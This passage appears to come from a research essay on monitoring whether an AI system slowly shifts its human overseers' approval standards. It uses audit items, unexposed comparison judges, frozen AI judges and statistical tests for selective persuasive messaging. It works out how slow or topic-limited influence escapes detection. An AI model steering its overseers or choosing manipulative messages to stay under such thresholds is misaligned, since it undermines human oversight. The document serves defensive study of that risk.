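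Recognition is more damaging if it increases over time. Suppose that overseers drift by half a point a month, and that the share of items they recognise rises steadily from zero to half after two years and three quarters after three. The measured shift peaks at 6 points after two years and then falls. After three years, the overseers have shifted by 18 points, but the audit measures a shift of 4.5. The original monitor would probably raise an alarm by chance near the peak, but anyone who looked at the chart afterwards would think the overseers were recovering.

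The organisation should therefore measure recognition directly. The Houston laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a blind case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts must explain their reasoning, which helps the laboratory improve its tests. The 51 discoveries are still probably an undercount, because an analyst can recognise a test without reporting it. Hundl and colleagues found that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

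Some correct guesses that an item is a test are luck. One Houston examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. To correct for lucky guesses, the organisation can compare how often overseers flag audit items and ordinary cases as suspected tests. If they flag 12% of audit items and 4% of ordinary cases, they recognise about (0.12 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 8%, of audit items.

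The clues were often minor. Houston's analysts noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer's, blood samples with consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it. Two analysts who worked near each other realised they had received the same drug sample. In an AI company, the clues might be an old date, an unused account name or a broken link. A useful check is to train a classifier to distinguish audit items from ordinary cases using only the information overseers see. If it succeeds, its designers can find and remove the clues. The same check is worth running for AI overseers, which may recognise tests too.

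### When influence affects only some topics

Influence limited to certain topics dilutes the measurement in the same way. Suppose the audit items cover ten equally common topics, each with a known approval rate of 30%, and overseers become 10 points more lenient about one of them. The pooled approval rate rises by only one point. With a threshold of three standard errors and 80% power, a pooled test needs about 31,000 verdicts to detect this, compared with 310 if the shift affected every topic. At 400 verdicts a month, that would take more than six years.

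Testing each topic separately avoids the dilution. The organisation can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 0.27% across ten tests by raising each topic's threshold from 3 to 3.64 standard errors. Each topic then needs about 420 verdicts, or 4,200 in total, which takes less than a year.

Dividing the topics too finely loses most of this advantage. If the organisation used a hundred narrow topics and the influence affected ten of them, each topic would need a threshold of 4.2 standard errors. The organisation would then need about 21,000 verdicts for an 80% chance that at least one affected topic triggered an alarm. It should choose a few broad topics before seeing the results. A rare but dangerous topic should receive more audit items than its share of traffic, since a topic with 1% of traffic would otherwise get only four of the 400 monthly items.

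If influence and recognition occur together, their effects multiply. When influence is limited to a tenth of topics and half the items are recognised, the pooled shift is a twentieth of its real size, and detecting it requires 400 times as many verdicts.

The same arithmetic applies when influence affects only a few overseers. The organisation might want to test each overseer individually, but it would have to wait for enough data. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining data over time and using a large, representative set of threat images in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected images each screener must see for 70% of the variance in screeners' scores to reflect real differences between them. The number was 93 in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because nearly everyone was scoring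 close to the maximum by then. If 20 overseers share 400 audit items a month, each sees only 20 and takes about five months to reach 100.

### Repeating and replacing items

Showing the same case twice removes any difference in difficulty between the first measurement and the second. The repeated controls in the study by Zhang, Wang and Chen worked this way. Repeating cases can also reduce the number of verdicts needed. If an overseer's first and second verdicts on the same case have a correlation of 0.6, exact repeats need only 40% as many verdicts as fresh cases.

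But an overseer may remember the case and repeat the earlier verdict to be consistent, which makes standards look stable. If overseers remember a share m of the repeated cases, the measured shift is multiplied by 1 − m, as with recognition. Once m exceeds about 37%, this loss outweighs the gain from using repeats. The break-even point is probably lower than that, since some of the correlation may come from memory.

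An organisation with many overseers can reduce the risk that they recognise repeated cases by showing each case to different people at different times, though overseers can still discuss a memorable case with each other. An AI overseer without long-term memory can judge exact repeats without recognising them, unless a developer has included them in its training data.

Matched variants keep the substance of a case but change its names, figures and wording. Overseers are less likely to remember them, but a small change can make a request more or less acceptable. Palermo found that differences between individual answers accounted for 22% of the variation in raters' accuracy, and differences between raters for 3%. Random differences between variants average out over a large set, but consistent ones remain, so the organisation should have separate groups judge the two versions during the same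 period before relying on them.

Another option is to replace part of the pool regularly and keep some common items to link the old pool to the new one. Uto (2020) explains a standard way to do this in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*. In a many-facet Rasch model of approvals, the log-odds of approval equal the acceptability of the case minus the severity of the overseer. Because the acceptability of the common items is known, verdicts on them show the overseers' current severity, which can then be used to estimate the acceptability of the new cases.

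Uto cites a rule of thumb that tests need at least five common tasks and five common raters, but notes that it was proposed without justification. Five of each would be far too few here, because five overseers judging five common cases give only 25 verdicts per pool, and the difference between the two approval rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

Using more common items makes the link more accurate but also makes those items more likely to leak. If overseers repeat the verdicts they remember on leaked items but judge new cases more leniently, the model will estimate that the overseers' severity hasn't changed and that the new cases are more acceptable. This would hide the shift in the whole pool, not only in the common items.

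The simplest design is a large pool of cases in which the organisation uses each case only once. Before exposure begins, it could collect 9,600 cases with one verdict on each, divide them randomly into 24 monthly sets, and give each case to an overseer who hasn't seen it before. Random division makes the sets equally difficult on average, so they need no shared cases to link them. The 9,600 original verdicts also serve as a baseline. The main drawback is that the cases will begin to look old, and updating their dates and details may introduce new clues that they are audit items.

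The organisation should retire an item after a fixed number of uses, when somebody recognises it, or when a policy change makes it irrelevant, but not because of how overseers have recently judged it. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%, which is sensible if the aim is to tell good screeners from poor ones. But if the organisation dropped the cases overseers had begun to approve more often, it would lose evidence that their judgement had shifted.

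### What audit items can't measure

Audit items can't measure influence that depends on a feature they lack, however many the organisation uses. Houston's laboratory limits its blind fingerprint cases to property and non-violent crimes because examiners search prints from those cases only in a local database, where the laboratory has registered its staff's prints under false names. If examiners became less careful with prints from murders, these tests wouldn't reveal it.

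An audit pool collected before exposure will have many gaps of this kind. It won't contain the AI system's latest style of argument, requests from new projects, or hours-long conversations between an overseer and the system. Overseers might have learned to trust any request that comes with a certain kind of fluent risk assessment, while judging older requests as before. The organisation could ask the current system to write new justifications for old cases, but this covers only the features somebody has thought of.

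The best remedy is to re-judge a random sample of live cases, since these have the same features as ordinary cases. The organisation compares the overseer's verdict on each case with that of a second judge, ideally one who has not been exposed to the AI system. If they disagree on a share q of the n cases, the difference between their approval rates has a standard error of about √(q/n). With 400 cases and 20% disagreement, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, about the same as for 400 audit items with a known baseline.

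The sample must be random. Palermo's examination programme had a second rater score 15% of answers independently, and supervisors also checked work by raters whose results looked doubtful. The supervisors' checks help correct individual raters, but they can't provide an estimate for the whole group because they focus on suspected problems.

If each request takes 15 minutes to re-judge, re-judging 400 requests a month takes 100 hours of work, and a 15% sample of 10,000 requests would take 375 hours. Hidden audit items also take up the overseers' own time, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff.

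Even a random sample of live cases will contain few examples of a rare feature. If the influence affects 1% of requests, a monthly sample of 400 will include about four affected requests. To re-judge 100 such cases in a month, the organisation would have to re-judge all 10,000 requests, unless it already suspected which feature mattered and could sample requests with that feature more heavily.

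## Unexposed comparison judges

An overseer and an unexposed judge may disagree about a live case for reasons unrelated to the AI system, because people's standards also change on their own. The calculations for a fixed baseline, in which slow influence was detected at a smaller shift than fast influence, did not account for such changes. When standards do change on their own, slow influence can require a larger shift than fast influence before it is detected.

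### Standards that wander

Suppose an overseer's approval rate for comparable cases follows a random walk, moving up or down each month by an independent random step with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The steps partly cancel, so after T months the rate is typically √T points from where it started, or about 3.5 points after one year and 6 after three.

Influence that adds d points a month moves the standard by d × T points in the same time. It stands out at three standard errors when d × T = 3√T, which gives

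T = 9/d²

shift = 9/d.

At half a point a month, this takes 36 months, by which time the overseer has shifted by 18 points. At a quarter of a point a month, it takes 144 months, and the shift reaches 36 points. Halving the rate doubles the shift that stays hidden, so slowness itself hides influence here. Only the ends of the scale limit how far the overseer can move.

More audit items wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the organisation measures the overseer's standard exactly. A cleverer analysis of the months in between wouldn't help either, because the best estimate of d is the average monthly step, which depends only on where the standard began and where it is now. These times give only an even chance of an alarm, and a 90% chance takes twice as long.

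### Standards that return to a usual level

An overseer's standard may instead tend to return to a usual level. Someone who has been lenient in March is then likely to be slightly lenient in April and back to normal by summer. In a simple model, a fraction φ of each month's departure from the usual level carries over to the next month, and a new random disturbance is added. The months are unrelated if φ is 0, and the model approaches a random walk as φ approaches 1.

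Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how long it takes to find a steady trend in such data. They were interested in records of ozone and ultraviolet radiation, but the mathematics is general. For monthly measurements, the number of years needed is about

n = [(3.3σ/ω) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3),

where σ is the standard deviation of the monthly departures and ω is the trend per year. The 3.3 corresponds to a threshold of two standard errors and 90% power. If the departures have a standard deviation of 10%, a trend of 5% a decade takes about 16 years to detect when φ is 0 and 23 years when φ is 0.5. Someone who ignored the link between months would therefore expect an answer seven years too early.

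To compare the two kinds of wandering, the table below replaces 3.3 with 3, which matches the threshold and the even chance of detection used for the random walk. It assumes that half of each departure carries over and that the monthly disturbances again have a standard deviation of one point:

| Influence per month | Time to detect, random walk | Shift by then | Time to detect, standard returns | Shift by then |
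|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 years | 18 points | 12 months | 6.0 points |
| 0.25 points | 12 years | 36 points | 19 months | 4.8 points |
| 0.1 points | 75 years | more than the scale allows | 35 months | 3.5 points |
| 0.05 points | 300 years | more than the scale allows | 56 months | 2.8 points |

When standards return to a usual level, slower influence is again detected at a smaller shift. The formula assumes that influence accumulates while chance departures from that level fade. If influence also faded, the shift would level off, as described earlier.

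The formula requires φ to be below 1, so it doesn't cover a random walk. When φ is 0.9, an exact calculation shows that detecting a drift of 0.05 points a month takes about 12 years, by which time the shift has reached 7 points. A short record also gives a poor estimate of φ. In an example from Weatherhead and colleagues, the formula predicts 13.6 years, but if φ is estimated from only two years of data, the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 20 years.

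### Which kind human judges show

The longest record comes from Slovenia's school-leaving examination. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed the scores that 221 raters gave to almost 39,000 essays from 2010 to 2014, with two raters per essay. If raters' leniency followed a random walk, the correlation between their leniency in two different years should weaken as the years get further apart, but it averaged 0.45 for neighbouring years and was 0.53 between 2010 and 2014. This pattern looks more like each rater having a lasting personal standard, with some noise each year.

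This is encouraging, but five annual measurements could easily miss a small random walk. The raters also had to attend training on the scoring criteria, which may have pulled them back towards a common standard. Overseers without such training might drift more. Zupanc and Štrumbelj's model also forces the raters' biases to sum to zero, so it can't show a drift that all the raters share.

There is much less evidence from AI oversight. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) compared two reviewers who scored the same batches of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. In nine batches between May and August 2026, the same reviewer was always stricter, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied by more than chance would explain but had no trend. This fits with each reviewer fluctuating around a usual level, although three months is too short to rule out a slow random walk.

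Studies of shorter periods don't settle the question. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* models people's standards as returning to a usual level, but over successive decisions in an experiment rather than over months. On balance, the evidence favours the view that an individual's standards return to a usual level. It provides almost no information about drift shared by a whole group, which is the main reason to have a comparison group.

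### Subtracting the change in unexposed judges

Suppose exposed overseers approved 30% of audit items before they began working with the AI system and 38% a year later, while unexposed judges went from 31% to 36% on the same items. The exposed group's approval rate rose eight points and the unexposed group's rose five, so the estimated effect of exposure is three points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The effect of a new policy or a public scandal cancels out if it is the same for both groups, and so does any constant difference between them.

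Zhang and Esposito use a similar comparison to check whether their interviewing agent improved. Between May and September, the number of support tickets about interviews stayed roughly flat, while tickets about technical issues, which the same users filed through the same system, grew. Relative to technical tickets, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month, a decline that the raw count doesn't show. The conclusion that the agent improved depends on the assumption that both kinds of ticket would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Comparing overseers requires a similar assumption, that both groups would have changed equally if neither had met the AI system.

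Averaging over many judges also reduces the effect of individual wandering. If each of k judges in a group follows an independent random walk with steps of one point, the difference between two such groups has a standard deviation of √(2T/k) after T months. Influence then stands out at three standard errors after

T = 18/(k × d²)

months. With 25 judges in each group and influence of half a point a month, the 36 months fall to about 3.

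By then, however, the overseers have shifted by only 1.4 points, which is too little to see in a few hundred verdicts. With 400 audit items a month for each group, each month's difference has a standard error of 3.2 points from sampling alone. Let S be the square of that standard error, 10.5, and let Q be the variance that wandering adds each month, which is 2/25 = 0.08. If the organisation knows where both groups started and weights the months as well as possible, influence reaches three standard errors when

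T − tanh(aT)/a = 9Q/d², where a = √(Q/S)

and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For short periods this reduces to the formula for a trend without wandering, and for long ones it approaches the formula for wandering alone:

| Influence per month | Time to detect, wandering only | Shift by then | Time to detect, wandering and sampling error | Shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 months | 1.4 points | 12 months | 5.9 points |
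| 0.25 points | 12 months | 2.9 points | 23 months | 5.6 points |
| 0.1 points | 6 years | 7.2 points | 7 years | 8.3 points |
| 0.05 points | 24 years | 14 points | 25 years | 15 points |

Sampling error is the main obstacle to detecting the faster kinds of influence, and more audit items would help. The slower kinds are hard to detect mainly because of wandering, so the organisation would need more judges. A comparison group of this size makes slow influence much harder to hide than with one overseer, but influence of 0.05 points a month still takes decades to detect.

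That pessimistic result depends on the random-walk assumption. If half of each judge's departure carried over from one month to the next, comparing the same two groups would reveal influence of 0.05 points a month after about four years, when the shift had reached 2.4 points. So it is worth measuring how the organisation's own judges vary, ideally for as long as possible before exposure begins.

### How many judges

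Detecting an influence of 0.05 points a month within five years would take about 120 judges in each group, even if the organisation could measure their standards exactly. With 400 audit items a month for each group, detection would take about seven years. Few organisations could keep that many qualified people away from AI, so most should accept that they can't detect influence this slow if their judges' standards follow a random walk.

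The size of the smaller group largely determines how well the comparison works. When the groups differ in size, 1/a + 1/b replaces 2/k, where a and b are now the numbers of judges in the two groups. With fifty people divided equally, the comparison detects influence of half a point a month in about 3 months, ignoring sampling error. With 45 exposed overseers and 5 comparison judges, it takes 8 months. A single comparison judge raises this to about 37 months, because that judge's own wandering isn't averaged with anyone else's. *Toward AI epidemiology (2025)* says that two or three judges are too few to estimate reliably how much judges in general vary. With so few, the results apply only to the judges used.

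Adding judges doesn't help if they all wander together. Suppose the exposed overseers work under one manager and the comparison judges under another, and each manager's changing emphasis moves the whole group in independent monthly steps of 0.3 points. However many judges each group had, this alone would delay detection to more than six months for influence of half a point a month, and to 54 years for influence of 0.05 points a month. The organisation should therefore spread both groups over many teams or, if it can't, count each team as a single judge when calculating uncertainty.

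### Who is exposed, and when

If overseers choose whether to work with the AI system, enthusiasts will probably join first, and their standards might have changed faster even without it. Random assignment removes this bias on average. The colonoscopy study, for example, would have been much easier to interpret if a randomly chosen group of doctors had continued without the AI aid.

An organisation that can't randomise could check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before exposure, but this is a weak test. With six months of verdicts on 400 audit items a month for each group, the standard error of the difference between the two trends is about 0.8 points a month, so the trends could easily differ by half a point a month without anyone noticing.

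If management is unwilling to deny a useful system to half its staff for years, it can stagger the start. With 50 overseers, for instance, it could choose ten at random to begin in January, ten more in April, and so on. Those still waiting serve as the comparison group, and each new cohort repeats the experiment. If each cohort's verdicts begin to shift when that cohort starts, rather than all on one calendar date, a change in policy is an unlikely explanation.

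The comparison loses much of its value when the last cohort starts. If exposure adds half a point a month, overseers who began a year apart will remain six points apart, however far both cohorts move. Comparing their changes from then on would show no effect, even though the influence continues. If the effect levels off after a year, the gap disappears too once the later cohort catches up. At least one group should therefore remain unexposed for as long as the organisation needs to measure the shift.

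When no unexposed people are available, the organisation can compare the overseers' verdicts on requests the AI system handles with their verdicts on similar requests it doesn't handle, much as Zhang and Esposito compare two kinds of ticket. This removes shifts that affect all of a person's verdicts. But it also hides any influence from the AI system that spreads from one kind of request to the other, so it's a useful addition to a comparison group but a poor replacement for one.

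### Models in which severity changes

Simple averages work well when both groups judge the same items. In practice people go on leave, and no two overseers judge exactly the same cases. The many-facet Rasch model described earlier can handle this, but its usual form assumes that a judge's severity never changes.

The model in Uto (2022), *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets a rater's severity change over time. Severity in each period equals severity in the previous period plus a random step, whose typical size differs from rater to rater. Linking neighbouring periods makes better use of limited data. In simulations with two raters per essay, the typical error in estimating a rater's severity was 0.28 standard deviations of essay quality, compared with 0.40 for a model that treated each period separately.

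Uto also tested the model on real scores. Ten raters marked 134 essays over four days, and further raters marked them under instructions to drift. The model correctly showed one of these further raters becoming steadily stricter and another steadily more lenient. But these raters' severity changed a lot in four days, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model detects slow influence. The model also fitted the scores better than one without links between days. Uto didn't compare it with a model in which raters return to a usual level, so the better fit doesn't show that raters follow a random walk.

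A designer looking for influence has to change the model, because it would otherwise treat a steady push as more wandering. One way is to write

severity this month = severity last month − d × exposure + random step,

where exposure is 1 in months when the person works with the AI system and 0 otherwise. The estimate of d then plays the same part as the difference-in-differences.

The analyst must also specify in advance how much drift to expect, and this assumption matters most when there are few verdicts. In Uto's simulations with two or three raters per essay, assuming that raters were very stable shrank the estimated changes, while a loose assumption made stable raters look unstable. An organisation that assumed stability could therefore miss the drift it was looking for. It should try several assumptions and test each on simulated slow drift.

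A model of this kind cannot identify a drift common to all judges unless something else stays fixed, because the scores look the same whether every judge has become more lenient or the work has improved. The same ambiguity arises in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014), where two years of scores for 458 teachers could change because of the teaching or the raters. Unexposed judges and repeated or comparable audit items provide the fixed points.

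Zhang and Esposito's data show how much a change of judges can affect a measured trend. They analysed 2,611 of the agent's interviews from March to August 2026. One reviewer scored alone until a stricter one joined in May. Before they adjusted for the reviewers, the average score showed almost no trend, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. After the adjustment, it rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month. They recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers, keeping at least one reviewer across all batches, and estimating the differences between reviewers within batches before reporting any trend.

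The stricter reviewer's severity varied with what he was judging. He scored the agent 1.40 standard deviations lower than his colleague did on response delays but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation, and he reported fewer critical failures. A single severity figure per judge would hide this variation, so severity, like the baseline, needs a separate estimate for each important class of request.

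The order of cases may also matter. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model (2026)* allows a rater's severity to depend on the quality of the previous piece of work. If exposed overseers see each audit item after polished AI-written requests and comparison judges see it after rough human ones, the groups' judgments might differ for this reason alone. The comparison judges therefore need similar ordinary work around their audit items, which makes them considerably more expensive than judges who see only those items.

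### How a comparison group fails

Comparison judges may pick up some of the same influence if they use a public chatbot built on the same model as the system they are meant to avoid. If the true influence is half a point a month and comparison judges receive half as much as the exposed overseers, the difference between the groups grows by only a quarter of a point a month. In the example with 25 judges in each group, detection then takes 23 months instead of 12, by which time the exposed overseers have shifted by 11 points. If both groups receive the same influence, the difference stays at zero however far they move.

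The organisation can regularly ask both groups which AI systems they use at work and at home. It shouldn't simply drop comparison judges who have used one, because those who remain may differ from the exposed overseers in other ways. It is safer to analyse everyone in their original group and treat the result as an underestimate of the influence.

Influence can also reach comparison judges through their colleagues. Many organisations hold calibration meetings, where reviewers discuss difficult cases until they agree. Suppose exposure moves the exposed overseers by half a point a month, and each month's meeting closes a fifth of the gap between the groups by moving both equally towards each other. The gap then levels off at 2.5 points, while both groups continue to drift. After two years the exposed overseers have moved by about 7 points and the comparison judges by about 5, although nobody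 in the comparison group has used the system. The groups need separate meetings, preferably with written guidance that no exposed overseer helped draft.

If the two groups are kept apart in different offices, each may develop its own habits. Randomly assigning several small sites to each group is better than using one large site per group. But there are usually few sites, and the effective size of the panel is then closer to the number of sites than to the number of people.

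Finally, people who stay away from the AI system may stop being able to judge its work. They won't know the latest tools or the projects behind new requests, so they may reject requests they don't understand. Exposed overseers, meanwhile, may approve more because they have learned something true about the system's reliability. Both effects would widen the gap between the two groups' approval rates, whether or not the difference is harmful. The organisation can reduce the problem by training comparison judges with material the AI system didn't write, and by using cases that a competent person can judge from the file. It could also recruit new comparison judges every year or two, as long as the old and new ones judge the same cases for a while.

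### Frozen AI judges

An AI model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no memory between cases avoids many of these difficulties. It can judge a case in five years as it would today, and it doesn't pick up colleagues' views in meetings. It is also cheap enough to judge every live case, not just a sample.

A frozen judge can't replace unexposed people, though, because it isn't affected by the background changes that difference-in-differences is meant to remove. If a new policy leads all human reviewers to approve more, the frozen judge won't change, and the gap between it and the exposed overseers will grow without any influence from the AI system. A frozen judge is better for detecting changes in the cases. If its approval rate for live cases rises, the requests have become either more acceptable or better suited to its weaknesses.

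An unexposed judge will also become outdated. A model frozen in 2026 has no training data on a programming library released in 2028, and its prompt may describe a policy nobody follows any more. Updating the prompt creates a new judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that rewording the scoring instructions for English essays substantially changed which AI judges were strictest, though the order was much more stable for Portuguese essays.

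The greatest practical danger is that a supposedly frozen judge changes. Zhang and Esposito point out that a provider can change the model it serves under the same name, and that "a judge version is a rater". Sunkavalli had 12 AI models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score shifted by 19 to 133 points in every pair. During the study, one provider withdrew a model, which then failed to respond to any of the 12 test essays. The study is a single-author preprint that used one cloud platform, but anyone who relies on a hosted judge faces the same risk.

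An organisation can watch for such changes by having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% power, while the smallest shift needed about 100. Scoring 100 essays with both versions was also enough to remove the average difference between them. But two judges with the same average can still disagree on individual cases. After Sunkavalli corrected the strictest of the cheaper models using 100 human-scored essays, that model still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark.

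Replacing the judge during a monitoring programme makes drift harder to detect, even when everybody knows about the change. Weatherhead and colleagues studied the equivalent problem of replacing a measuring instrument. If the change happens halfway through the record and its size is unknown, detecting a trend takes at least 50% longer. Ignoring the change is worse, because a five-point jump in the middle of a two-year record looks like a trend of 0.3 points a month, which is close to the drift a monitor might be looking for. Measurements from both instruments over the same period recover much of the lost precision. It is safest for the organisation to hold the judge's weights itself and store them with the prompt, software and sampling settings. If it must use a hosted model, it should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available.

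A frozen judge can give perfectly repeatable verdicts and still share flaws with the system it judges. If both come from the same model family, the judge may prefer that system's style or overlook the same mistakes. More persuasive arguments can also win more approvals from an unchanged judge. If the same arguments persuade exposed overseers, the two approval rates will rise together and the difference between them will not reveal the effect.

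*Toward AI epidemiology* uses judges from different model families to check for this kind of self-preference. An organisation can also have the frozen judge decide each case twice, once with the system's arguments and once with only the request and the evidence. A growing gap between the two verdicts would suggest that the arguments have become more persuasive. The organisation would still need unexposed human experts to judge a random sample, because models from different families may share blind spots too.

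## Deciding what an alarm, or its absence, means

Even when a comparison with unexposed judges shows that exposure changed the overseers' verdicts, the change may be an improvement. Overseers learn from experience, and a monitor that counts approvals can't distinguish learning from harmful influence.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of this kind. The researchers hired people online to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and compared their answers with those of more careful raters. People working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave, and unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% in the third.

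The value of AI help changed too. In the second wave, Jain and colleagues looked at the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Raters were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. By the third wave, unassisted raters were right 74.1% of the time on these sentences, and the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, conclusions and confidence did worse than unassisted raters, at 70.0%.

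Practice probably explains much of the improvement, since many raters had done similar tasks before. But accuracy would also have risen if the better raters were more likely to take part again.

Learning on this scale could nearly trigger the monitor in the running example, where overseers approve 30% of audit items. Suppose they judge 75.1% of the items correctly and are equally likely to make a mistake on acceptable and unacceptable ones. The 30% approval rate then implies that about 10% of the items are acceptable and that most of the approvals are mistakes. If accuracy rises to 82.7%, the approval rate falls to about 24%. The monitor would register a six-point shift towards strictness, although the overseers had only become more accurate.

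When experts agree on the right answers, the organisation can distinguish learning from growing leniency by measuring approval rates separately for acceptable and unacceptable items. Learning raises the rate for acceptable items and lowers it for unacceptable ones, while growing leniency raises both.

Many verdicts have no agreed right answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, distinguishes "legitimate" changes of preference from those that training might ignore. One sign of a legitimate change is that the person has deliberated over all the information in the case. Two overseers could reach the same higher approval rate, one because it started reading the security log attached to each request and the other because it stopped.

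Standards can also change because people get used to better AI systems. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that verdicts on unchanged models became steadily harsher from 2023 to 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from different models. Individual raters became harsher, so turnover can't be the whole explanation. They became less likely to consider answers good enough, but their preferences between answers didn't shift. The change affected all models alike, so comparing each model with unchanged models rated in the same period removed its effect. An organisation could make a similar comparison by mixing outputs from an unchanged older system into the overseers' ordinary work.

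### Looking for manipulation in the messages

A more direct approach is to examine the AI system's messages for signs of manipulation. Wei Dai, whose 2018 post raised the general problem, debated with Paul Christiano whether this could work. Christiano had imagined automated systems that read each incoming message first and warn the recipient about its intended effect. Dai asked how such a filter would handle an attacker whose AI assistant talks to Christiano, possibly for a very long time, to make him adopt some moral theory and spread it to his friends. Each message would look like part of a normal conversation about ethics.

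Dai considered a filter that predicts what an uninfluenced person would say and flags anything unusual. But people change their minds for good reasons, so the filter would have to predict those changes too. People would also hesitate to express a new opinion if others' filters would flag it. Monitoring overseers could have the same effect if the organisation treated every shift as a fault, because overseers who had learned something would have a reason to keep judging as before.

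Christiano preferred to consider a message's likely effects rather than whether its sender was malicious. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose an attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always sends the one most likely to move the reader towards a certain conclusion. An equally capable defender can see which way each message pushes. One message could push that way by chance, but after a few the defender would notice that they push in the same direction surprisingly often.

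He also considered an idealised case in which the defender's AI has all the information the attacker has. He argued that the attacker then can't predict which way a message will move the AI's final estimate, because the AI takes into account why the attacker would send it.

Christiano conceded that the defender can't tell whether someone is selecting messages or whether honest discussion would lead to the same conclusion, because the attacker sees the natural alternatives to each message and the defender sees only the message that was sent. He thought this problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender wants to defer to other people's judgment. The first condition will often hold in AI oversight. For example, a coding agent that has worked on a project for hours may have a lot of information about it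 that its reviewer lacks.

We can estimate how quickly a surplus of messages pushing in one direction would become visible. Suppose the defender can rank messages by how strongly they push towards approval, and knows the median for naturally written messages. If an AI system always sends the stronger of two natural messages, the one it sends falls below the median only when both do. This happens 25% of the time, so 75% of the messages sent fall above the median.

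Without selection, the share above the median would be 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n for n messages. The surplus of 25 percentage points equals three standard errors when n is 36. If the system selects only one message in ten this way, the surplus is 2.5 points and the defender needs 3,600 messages:

| How often the system selects | Share of messages above the median | Messages needed for three standard errors | Selected messages by then |
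|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 75% | 36 | 36 |
| 1 time in 10 | 52.5% | 3,600 | 360 |
| 1 time in 100 | 50.25% | 360,000 | 3,600 |

If the system attached one message to each of 10,000 requests a month, the defender would reach 3,600 messages in about 11 days and 360,000 in three years. As with slow drift, rarer selection has less effect each month but can have a larger total effect before anyone notices.

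These figures assume that the defender judges persuasiveness as well as the system does, that successive messages are independent, and that the defender knows in advance which conclusion to look for. They also assume that the defender knows the median for honest messages, which is the most doubtful assumption. If the estimate is slightly too low, so that 52.5% of honest messages fall above it, an honest system will look exactly like one that selects one message in ten. Collecting more messages would then make the defender more confident, wrongly, that the honest system is selecting messages.

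An organisation that runs the AI system can partly overcome the limitation Christiano described by generating alternative justifications. It could have a different model write several for the same request, then ask a judge to rank them alongside the system's own by persuasiveness. If the system's justification usually ranks first, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation. The system may be better at explaining things, and an honest assistant also tries to choose the clearer of two explanations.

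### Checks after an alarm

Some alarms will be due to chance. An organisation that monitors fifty classes of request with the original threshold can expect about 16 false alarms in ten years. If its monitor also detects one real shift every two years, only 5 of about 21 alarms will be real. The organisation should still stop using the affected verdicts to train AI systems immediately after any alarm, since a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. It can then work through the following checks, starting with the one that rules out the most common explanations.

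1. Re-judge unchanged cases. The organisation gives overseers more cases from the sealed baseline pool, without telling them why. A shift that was only chance should disappear. The month that triggered the alarm shouldn't count towards the new estimate, because it stood out partly by being extreme. With a baseline of 2,400 verdicts, 1,200 new ones give about a 90% chance of confirming a real shift of 6.9 points at three standard errors.

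This check also helps rule out a change in the cases. If overseers now approve more live requests but treat the sealed cases as before, either the requests have changed or the overseers are responding to something the sealed cases lack. The developer's list of updates can't settle which, because the system may change in ways the list doesn't show. Zhang and Esposito found that their interviewing agent's reliability also changed materially between logged updates. If the shift appears on the sealed cases too, the overseers' standard has moved, but the cause is still unknown.

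2. Look for a dose-response relationship, in which overseers with more exposure have shifted further. Suppose half the overseers worked with the AI system for two days a week and shifted by an average of four points over a year, while the other half worked with it for four days a week and shifted by eight. With 4,800 audit verdicts divided equally between the groups, the four-point difference is about three standard errors.

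That is reasonable evidence if the organisation assigned the hours at random. If overseers chose their own hours, the more lenient ones may have chosen to use the system more, so the organisation would have to subtract each group's baseline. With only 1,200 baseline verdicts per group, the adjusted difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Even a clear dose-response relationship is compatible with learning, because people who use a system more also learn more about it.

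3. Test for reversal after a break. The organisation can randomly choose half the exposed overseers to work without the AI system for three months while the others continue. If 80% of a shift survives each month, an eight-point shift will fall to about four points. Detecting that fall at three standard errors takes about 2,500 verdicts before the break and 2,500 after it. If 90% survives, the shift falls only to 5.8 points, and the organisation needs about 8,000 verdicts each time.

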